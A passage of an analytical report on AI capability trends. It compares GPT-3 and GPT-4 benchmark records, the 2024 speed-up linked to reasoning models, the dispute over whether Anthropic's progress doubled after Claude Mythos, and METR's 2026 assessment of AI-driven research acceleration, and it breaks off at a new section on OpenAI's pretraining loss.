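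If 121.9 were the right value for GPT-4, the pause would disappear. Claude 3 Opus scored 4.6 points higher eight and a half months later, a rate of 6.4 points a year, which is also the slope of Epoch AI's whole trend line for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's update may have made the model worse on some of the benchmarks. But 121.9 is also inside the March version's 90% interval, so a difference that could be measurement error determines whether the scores show a jump and a pause or an ordinary trend.

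In the first reading, the pause has better support than the jump. The pause appears in two measures, although both depend heavily on GPT-4's own results, while the jump rests mainly on one uncertain ECI score and a trend line extended backwards. A plausible compromise is that GPT-4 was somewhere between on trend and a year early, mostly because OpenAI was ahead of everyone else. In March 2023, nobody could have distinguished this from a lasting speed-up.

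The table puts each model's position on the different records side by side.

| Record | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Size or compute, by date | 8 to 14 months ahead in parameters | on trend from GPT-3, up to 5 months ahead from PaLM (central estimates) |
| Loss, given compute | on trend, within about 1% | on trend, by OpenAI's own forecast |
| Average benchmark scores, given compute | on trend | on trend, from four benchmarks |
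| Arithmetic and unscrambling letters | above trend on all-or-nothing scores | no comparable extrapolation |
| Time horizon, by date | too uncertain to test | on trend from GPT-3 |
| ECI, by date | no score | 6 to 11 months ahead of later models' trend, or not ahead at all |

Some gaps in this record will probably remain. When it released the models, OpenAI reported GPT-3's loss on general writing and GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, so the two losses can't be compared. Outsiders also can't run the original GPT-3 on newer benchmarks, because OpenAI withdrew it in January 2024.

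## Reasoning models and the faster trend since 2024

An analyst has many more earlier models to compare a reasoning model with than the handful available for GPT-3 or GPT-4. Epoch AI's September 2026 data include 23 models, from GPT-4 onwards, that beat every earlier model of their kind, and 13 of them are reasoning models. METR and Epoch AI both find that progress sped up around 2024. It is less clear exactly when it sped up, why, and how much of the gain was a one-off jump.

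### The first hint, in METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon and reported that it had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% interval 166 to 240 days). OpenAI's o3 was well above the fitted line (p = 0.006), which suggested a faster pace in 2024 and early 2025. But only seven frontier models came from that period, so the team could not rule out noise and left a formal test for a change of slope to later work.

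Their estimates of the recent pace depended heavily on which models and tasks they included.

| Models | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | all | 207 days |
| 2023 to 2025 | all but the shortest | 172 days |
| 2024 only | all | 143 days |
| late 2023 to 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | about 70 days |

The last figure is probably too short. Annotators labelled the easiest SWE-bench Verified tasks as taking less than 15 minutes, which METR converted to about 4 minutes. But METR's contractors averaged about 33 minutes on the four they tried. Weak models solve mostly easy tasks, so underestimating how long those tasks take makes weak models look weaker and growth look faster.

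METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) projects that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate about two and a half years sooner if the trend is fitted only to 2024 and 2025.

The speed-up looked bigger with the larger task suite of January 2026. METR's doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth per year, 109 days about 10-fold and 89 days about 17-fold. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different mix of difficulty. Every version of the suite shows a faster recent pace, but how much faster depends on the tasks in it.

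### A hinge in April 2024

Epoch AI first looked for a break in the extended ECI, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It fitted two lines that meet at a single date, tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after. Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizons and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

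The hinge's BIC was 47.0, against 50.4 for a single line, which Epoch AI converts into odds of 5.7 to 1 for the hinge. That is moderate evidence, enough to move someone from odds of 4 to 1 against any change to about 1.4 to 1 in favour. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the hinge had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the hinge | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
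| Points a year after the hinge | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the hinge | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The two rates are fairly distinct, but the change from one to the other could have come at almost any point in a 17-month window. The earlier rate also depends on models from 2021 and 2022 with very uncertain scores. Epoch AI had compared the two-rate trend only with a straight line, so a smooth upward curve might have fit the data as well.

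### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 report set out to fill that gap. Epoch AI used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index that combines hard competition problems, both parts of FrontierMath and results from the MathArena leaderboard
- an index built from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

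It built the mathematics and WeirdML indexes with the same kind of formula as the ECI. It then fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from slowest to fastest implied growth.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | constant progress |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | a jump, a change of slope, or both |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a hinge | at most one change of slope |
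| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | acceleration that fades, holds steady or grows, depending on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | gains that themselves grow exponentially |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | infinite ability on a definite date |

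Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Across all three, the curve that separated reasoning models from the rest predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On any single measure, though, several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI declined to give a precise growth rate.

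The reasoning split has an advantage over the other seven curves because the analyst labels which models are reasoning models, while the other curves are fitted only to dates and scores. It therefore describes what happened well, but nobody could have used it as a forecast before the first reasoning models came out.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best. WeirdML tasks give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real break. The result is weak evidence that progress on WeirdML was steady, and it can't show whether the speed-up was general.

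### A jump and a steeper line

Epoch AI's September 2026 update measures the jump and the slope separately. Its reasoning line rises 14.2 points a year and its non-reasoning line 6.4. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The fitted jump is 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

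By 9 June 2026, the date of the last record in the data, the reasoning line had reached 162.0. The old line, if extended, would have reached about 143.7. The jump accounts for 4.7 points of that 18-point gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the other three-quarters.

The difference between a one-off jump and a faster trend also appears in time horizons. In Kwa and colleagues' worked example, going from o1's 39 minutes to a working month takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. A one-off doubling would shorten that by seven months, while halving the doubling time would shorten it by 2.4 years.

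The September 2024 jump in ECI is more robust than the increase in slope. Excluding GPT-4, the outlier that flattens the non-reasoning line, barely changes the jump, which becomes 4.9 points, but reduces the increase in slope from 7.8 points a year to 3.4.

### Why the hinge comes before the first reasoning model

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, a start in April 2024 is puzzling, because OpenAI released the first reasoning model that September. Even the latest date in Epoch AI's interval for the start is three weeks before that release.

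Time horizons give a similar result. One resampling test left out a random fifth of the record-setting models, refitted the hinge, and repeated this a few thousand times.

| Percentile of the fitted dates | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the hinge | January 2023 | late February 2024 | late April 2024 | early May 2024 | mid-May 2024 |

When the hinge is refitted with some models left out, half of the estimated dates fall within an 11-week window, and 95% come at least four months before o1-preview. These refits show only how much the date depends on individual models, so they are weaker evidence against reasoning models as the cause than they appear. An error from the shape of the hinge would affect every refit.

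The hinge does have such an error, because its two lines have to meet. Suppose ten models come out at equal intervals. The first five score 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104. The sixth is the first of a new kind and scores 108, three points above the old line. The next four score 110, 112, 114 and 116. The scores have no scatter and the trend doesn't change until the sixth release, but the new line, extended backwards, crosses the old one at the third. The best-fitting hinge is a compromise between the crossing point and the real break, and falls just after the fourth release.

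In general, if a jump of size *J* happens at time *T* and the slope rises from *b*₁ to *b*₂, the two lines cross at

*T* − *J* / (*b*₂ − *b*₁)

With Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the two trend lines cross 4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years before the first reasoning models, in early February 2024. A single hinge should then fall between February and September, and the fitted date of 8 April does. That date came from an older version of the index that included earlier models, so this only checks that the date is plausible and does not reproduce it. If GPT-4 is left out of the old line, the lines cross in spring 2023, which may help explain why some resampled hinges fall so early.

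The trend could therefore have broken in September 2024 even though the fitted hinge is in April. A real change in the spring is also possible, and time horizons give some reason to suspect one.

### What improved before o1

The table compares several models' original time horizons, as listed in Epoch AI's data, with the horizons expected on the same dates if GPT-4's 5.4 minutes had doubled every 196 days.

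| Model | Release | Time horizon (minutes) | GPT-4's horizon, extended (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 30 | 43 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 52 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 175 |

From February to October 2024, the time horizon of Anthropic's models grew more than fourfold, doubling every 107 days. None of those models was a reasoning model, but the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a longer horizon than the reasoning model o1-preview (22 minutes). So the fast growth started before reasoning models and didn't at first depend on them.

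However, much of this early growth was a recovery from the pause after GPT-4, and every model in the table up to o1 was still below the extended line. A line fitted only to models since 2024 is steeper because it starts at the bottom of that dip. The first model to pass the extended line was o3, and by November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five months ahead of it. On METR's larger task suite, which puts GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, the lead is more than nine months.

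The bend in METR's chart probably reflects a real gain in ability, even if "from 6 minutes to 30" is a misleading description of its size. The horizons of early 2024 fall between roughly 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. This could in principle have created a false speed-up. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons.

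### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better coding data

Several things changed within a few months of each other. According to Epoch AI, companies were using more reinforcement learning after pretraining and more compute for each answer, and models began to write out long chains of reasoning. "Reasoning models" is a convenient name for these changes together. Better training data for programming is another possible cause of the faster trend.

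Comparing models that share a base helps separate the effect of this package from improvements in pretraining. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, 25 days later. Epoch AI estimates that R1's extra training used only about 18% as much compute as V3's training. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, a gap equal to a full year of progress at the old rate. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day in July 2025. The "Thinking" version scored 144.8 and the "Instruct" version scored 139.0. Both gaps are somewhat larger than the fitted jump of 4.7 points.

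These pairs are the best evidence that the reasoning package caused the jump on the ECI. They can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because the reasoning version in each pair had both. The effect on time horizons was much smaller. R1's horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18, a gain of just over half a doubling, or about three and a half months at the long-run rate.

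Reinforcement learning is the more likely explanation for the growth in time horizons, because long tasks need skills that companies can train by rewarding success. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers used it to make models better at carrying out many steps in a row. They also read samples of failed attempts and found that a late-2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 attempts, while OpenAI's o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although o1's failures were on harder tasks.

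But models had begun to get better at recovering from mistakes with GPT-4o, in May 2024, which was not a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning may already have been helping ordinary models by then, or the improvement may have had another cause. Better coding data could explain the early gains of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but if it were the only cause, progress should also have sped up on WeirdML, where Epoch AI found no speed-up. Companies rarely publish what they train on or when they change their methods, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

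Other explanations fit the dates badly. Training on human ratings of a model's answers began too early to explain a speedup in 2024, since OpenAI had used it for InstructGPT by January 2022. AI is also unlikely to have caused the speedup by accelerating its own development, because the longest time horizon that METR had measured before April 2024 was under nine minutes.

The reasoning package probably caused the September 2024 jump, and reinforcement learning probably drove much of the steeper slope that followed. Part of the time-horizon growth earlier that year was a recovery from a slow 2023, and the rest has no established cause.

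How long the faster rate lasts depends on its cause. Kwa and colleagues warned that this kind of training could be a one-time boost, with growth slowing once companies had used up the easy gains, but they thought it more likely to raise the long-run rate. In the 21 months to June 2026, every record stayed within about two points of Epoch AI's reasoning line, with no sign of a slowdown.

### Where the speed-up may not apply

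As Epoch AI notes, the three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, as reinforcement learning requires. Progress may not have sped up in areas such as legal advice or management, where checking an answer takes judgement. No long-running benchmark covers enough of such work to test this.

Kwa and colleagues offer a partial check within software work. They scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, limited resources or the need to coordinate with others. Each extra point of messiness cut the average success rate by about eight percentage points. But progress was equally fast on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

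The check is limited because all the tasks were fairly tidy. Their average messiness was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas the team thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A computer could also score every task automatically, which made even the messiest ones suitable for reinforcement learning.

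## Claude Mythos and the dispute over a second speed-up

Epoch AI and METR both find that progress sped up around 2024. The debate over whether it has sped up again is mostly about Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, and analysts soon disagreed about whether the model was far ahead of the trend or roughly on it.

### One set of scores, two baselines

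Anthropic tracks its models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different set of benchmarks, some of them internal. Until April, its models' scores rose fairly steadily, by about 15.5 points a year. Mythos Preview then scored roughly eight points above Opus 4.6, a gain that would have taken about six months at the old rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, described this as about six months of progress in two months.

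The estimated size of the speed-up depends on where the analyst places the point at which the trend changes slope. When Anthropic placed it at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the change at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

Outsiders who converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale put Mythos Preview at about 161. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at 159.5 that day, so the model was about 1.5 points above the line, or five to six weeks ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's own September data does not include a score for Mythos Preview.

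Todd at first presented this as two indexes giving different answers. A commenter replied that both charts use the same scores from Anthropic. The writer Ramez Naam had only converted them so that OpenAI's and Google's models could appear on the same plot. The charts used different baselines. Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's earlier models but only slightly above the industry's best, because Anthropic had been behind. On the day Opus 4.6 came out with an ECI of 155.0, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2.

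The two indexes differ in content, but Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of how. His best guess is that AECI contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's ECI. If so, a model that improved mainly at long programming tasks would gain more on AECI than on the ECI.

The conversion also contained a scaling error. Epoch AI gives the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130. Todd reports that Anthropic gave 130 to the October 2024 version instead, which scores 134.3 on Epoch AI's scale. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, its scale puts GPT-5 20 points above the October version, while Epoch AI's puts it 15.7 points above, so every difference on Anthropic's scale is about 27% too large. A model that scores 160 on Epoch AI's scale would get 162.7 on Anthropic's. Todd had heard that the conversion didn't fully correct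 for this, so 161 is probably slightly too high.

The error matters when comparing Mythos Preview with the industry, because a difference of a point or two determines whether Mythos Preview was ahead of trend. It doesn't affect the claim that Anthropic sped up, because stretching the scale multiplies the old and new slopes by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

### Todd's explanations and what became of the indicators

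Todd accepted that Mythos Preview was probably ahead of trend on programming tasks and considered four explanations:

- The score was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount, which it couldn't keep doing. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.
- Models were learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that make progress on long tasks accelerate.
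- AI was making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could improve models three times as fast.

Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. The main evidence for the last was an informal, opt-in poll, with 130 responses, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what exactly the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt put the true gain at about 1.6 times. Todd calculated that this would make AI progress as a whole only about 1.2 times as fast, since research also needs compute. The poll also overstates the help staff had while building Mythos Preview, because they were using earlier, weaker models.

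Todd named five things to watch over the following three months. One was Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% reliability, which Todd expected to be around six hours, with about 40 hours at 50%. METR's tasks were too short for a precise measurement, and its range of 8.5 to 55 hours for the 50% horizon is consistent with both Todd's 40 hours and much slower progress.

Another question was whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April and scored 161.7, about 1.5 points above Epoch AI's line, while the standard version of GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, 1.5 points below it. Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June with 162.5, half a point above the line. Earlier records had scattered around the line by up to two points, so neither of the above-trend scores supports a second speed-up.

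Two of the indicators were economic. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and the price of renting AI chips had risen 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% a year. Both revenue and chip prices would rise if AI were becoming much more useful. But revenue also rises when a company takes customers from a rival, as Todd points out, so these figures could be evidence of a speed-up but couldn't show when it happened.

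Todd also hoped for better estimates of how much AI helps researchers. In a July note, METR (2026) started from something easier to count than opinions, which was that contributors at Anthropic were producing on average eight times as much code as before. The note models research as a combination of coding and other work. If AI makes coding *g* times as fast and people divide their time in the best way, a researcher's overall productivity rises by a factor of

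*U* = [β × *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Eight times as much code then implies a *U* of 2.7 to 2.9 for any σ between 0.5 and 2. If coding took a quarter of the time, *U* is only 1.6 to 1.7. Eight times as much code is therefore a long way from eight times as much research.

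### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the dispute came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

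The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR could date each one by the day most employees got access, which put them on the same timeline as the public models. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They said a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. On AECI alone, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

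The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Few tasks still separate the strongest models, and an index has to use those tasks to infer how far apart the models are, so the assumption matters most at the recent end of the line, where the speed-up is. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

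When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Readers can't check the central conclusion because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it said the material could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it listed the kinds of evidence involved, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

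The public AECI figures are therefore only part of METR's case. That is a reason to give METR's overall judgement some weight beyond what the index supports, but an outsider can't tell how much. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This weakens Todd's second explanation as an account of the change in slope, although a single unusually large run could still have caused a jump. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, its subjective guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty.

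Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

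In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the unredacted report.

Progress comes partly from more compute and partly from better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at the same pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If compute contributed half as much as algorithms, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

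Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to grow by the square of the desired gain, so a gain of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, roughly 10 times as much by Cotra's estimate.

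That is close to the 12 that employees reported, which Cotra finds surprising given how rough the estimate is. But the July count of code suggests a smaller gain. If researchers were only 1.6 to 2.9 times as productive, as in the two worked examples, Cotra's first two steps imply overall progress was about 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic has had stronger internal models since July, and counting code may miss help with designing and interpreting experiments. Still, the comparison suggests either that the uplift grew very quickly in a few months or that AI explains less of the doubling than METR's 80%.

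### A late arrival or a new speed-up?

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, offers a simpler account of METR's result. The industry's speed-up in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which overtook the others and so set the industry's trend for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. They had their own in late 2025, also of about two times, and Anthropic has since caught up. If each company sped up once, the frontier has not sped up twice. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were then too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's shouldn't be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

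Epoch AI's scores broadly support this account for OpenAI, which gained about 6 points a year from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and almost 16 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. The scores fit the account less well for Anthropic. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, at least seven months before the break that METR found. It scored 7.5 points above Anthropic's previous best, the largest single step in the company's record. The account could still be right if Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning only later in 2025, which is plausible but not shown in the public record.

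METR agrees that factors other than AI caused much of the late-2025 acceleration. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast in October 2026. If the cause was a delayed catch-up on training methods, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope. If AI is increasingly driving research, the line should keep getting steeper.

Others suspect that Anthropic's index jumped once, at Mythos, and then went back to growing at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that this explanation fits only the public models (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). With the unreleased models included, a single jump no longer fits, and the estimated speed-up is 1.9, up from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

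dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried something in between. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that the data fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Assuming that staff need ten weeks to turn a better model into better research raises the ratio to 1.69. dprkay's guess is that progress has now reached about twice the old rate, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

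The redrawn charts also show that the unreleased models add little. Two of them have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points differently, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same base models. Such near-copies confirm the public models' scores but are weak evidence about the slope. One of the two, labeled Model 3 Early on METR's chart, became Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. METR (2026) tested it in September and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

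In another chart, dprkay left out the Mythos models and found that the Opus series was rising by 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos series was rising by 27 to 29. If both rates continued, the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos ones, so one of the rates has to change. One possible reason Opus is rising faster is that Anthropic uses Mythos models to help train Opus models. That would be another form of catching up, within one company.

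### Anthropic's own line on Epoch AI's index

Since Epoch AI publishes every score, anyone can check whether Anthropic's trend line bends on an index that Anthropic doesn't control. The table includes only Anthropic models that scored higher than all of the company's earlier ones, and each rate is calculated from the first and last model of the period.

| Period | Gain in ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
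| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2024 to February 2025) | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February to September 2025) | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 (September 2025 to May 2026) | 10.8 | 16.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (September 2025 to June 2026) | 15.6 | 22.4 |

Anthropic gained 12.9 points a year over the first two periods combined, which roughly match METR's baseline. Progress since then has been 1.7 times as fast if measured to Fable 5, and 1.3 times as fast if measured to Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier.

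The slow stretch in 2025 also makes the later rate look better. Compared with the year to February 2025, progress since September 2025 has been about 1.4 times as fast with Fable 5 and 1.1 times as fast without it. METR raises the same concern about its own estimate. Anthropic also started from behind. In September 2025 its best model was three points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Fable 5 was slightly ahead of every other model. The best score outside Anthropic rose by 11.7 points over those months, so about a quarter of Anthropic's 15.6-point gain came from catching up.

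The choice of baseline matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, which is a more demanding comparison than METR's 19-month average. The policy also requires that AI be a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

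METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic's own stock-market filing says the company "may imminently meet" that threshold. Epoch AI's public scores through July give only weak support for a twofold speed-up, whichever baseline one uses. METR's claim depends on models released or finished after July, on AECI's different mix of tasks, and on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

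### The industry line, and Google DeepMind's

Measured against Epoch AI's trend line for the whole industry, progress had not sped up by the summer. Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on the line, and the strongest models released next did not beat it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 on 24 July, both about two points below the line.

This doesn't rule out a speed-up at Anthropic. The industry line follows whichever company is ahead, and on this index Anthropic took the lead only in June. Its faster pace, if it lasts, wouldn't show up until later records.

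*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models in its title now top the index. The September line reaches 168.0 when extended to 9 November, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic would have reached about 172 by then if it had continued from Fable 5 at 22.4 points a year. The four-point gap is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in a single recent score, and Epoch AI changed its statistical method five days before the release. A fair test therefore requires refitting the old line with the new method before comparing it with Fable 5.2's score.

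Google DeepMind provides the clearest contrast with Anthropic. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress from AI. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. However, its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

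This is evidence against the claim that writing code with AI is enough to double a company's rate of progress. It is weaker evidence against METR's conclusion, because Google DeepMind may use AI less effectively than Anthropic does, and its index measures something else. The company's account has also shifted. In late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

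### Progress on tasks with clear answers

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days) for time horizons. That is much shorter than the long-run figure of 196 days, but longer than the 89 days METR had found for models since 2024 with its earlier tasks. The update uses a different mix of tasks, so the two recent figures aren't strictly comparable. At face value, time horizons show the 2024 speed-up continuing and no sign of a second one.

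The update also tested judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can't easily use reinforcement learning to train either skill, because no program can check the result. METR's estimate for Anthropic applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to broader ability is uncertain.

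Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Extending METR's horizons with ECI scores gives frontier models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam puts that at 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's records of its own research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one implied by Google's (about 9 minutes). The horizon based on OpenAI's records also grew much more slowly from June to October than the one extrapolated from benchmarks.

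Part of that gap may come from how the companies define success. If enough requests are impossible or badly described, no model will complete 80% of the total. Naam also uses almost no data from Anthropic, the company at the centre of the dispute, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. But low performance on real tasks doesn't show that improvement is slow, so OpenAI's growth figures are the more relevant part of Naam's case. A second speed-up confined to tasks that a computer can grade would still matter to AI research, much of which consists of such tasks. It would matter much less for work where people have to judge the result.

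## OpenAI's pretraining loss and the measures that disagree with it

On 22 November 2026, two days after METR's capability update, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models since GPT-3.5. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index had shown no second speed-up across the industry. OpenAI's losses show a very large one beginning in early 2026, although its scores on Epoch AI's index kept rising at roughly the same pace as before.

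### What OpenAI published

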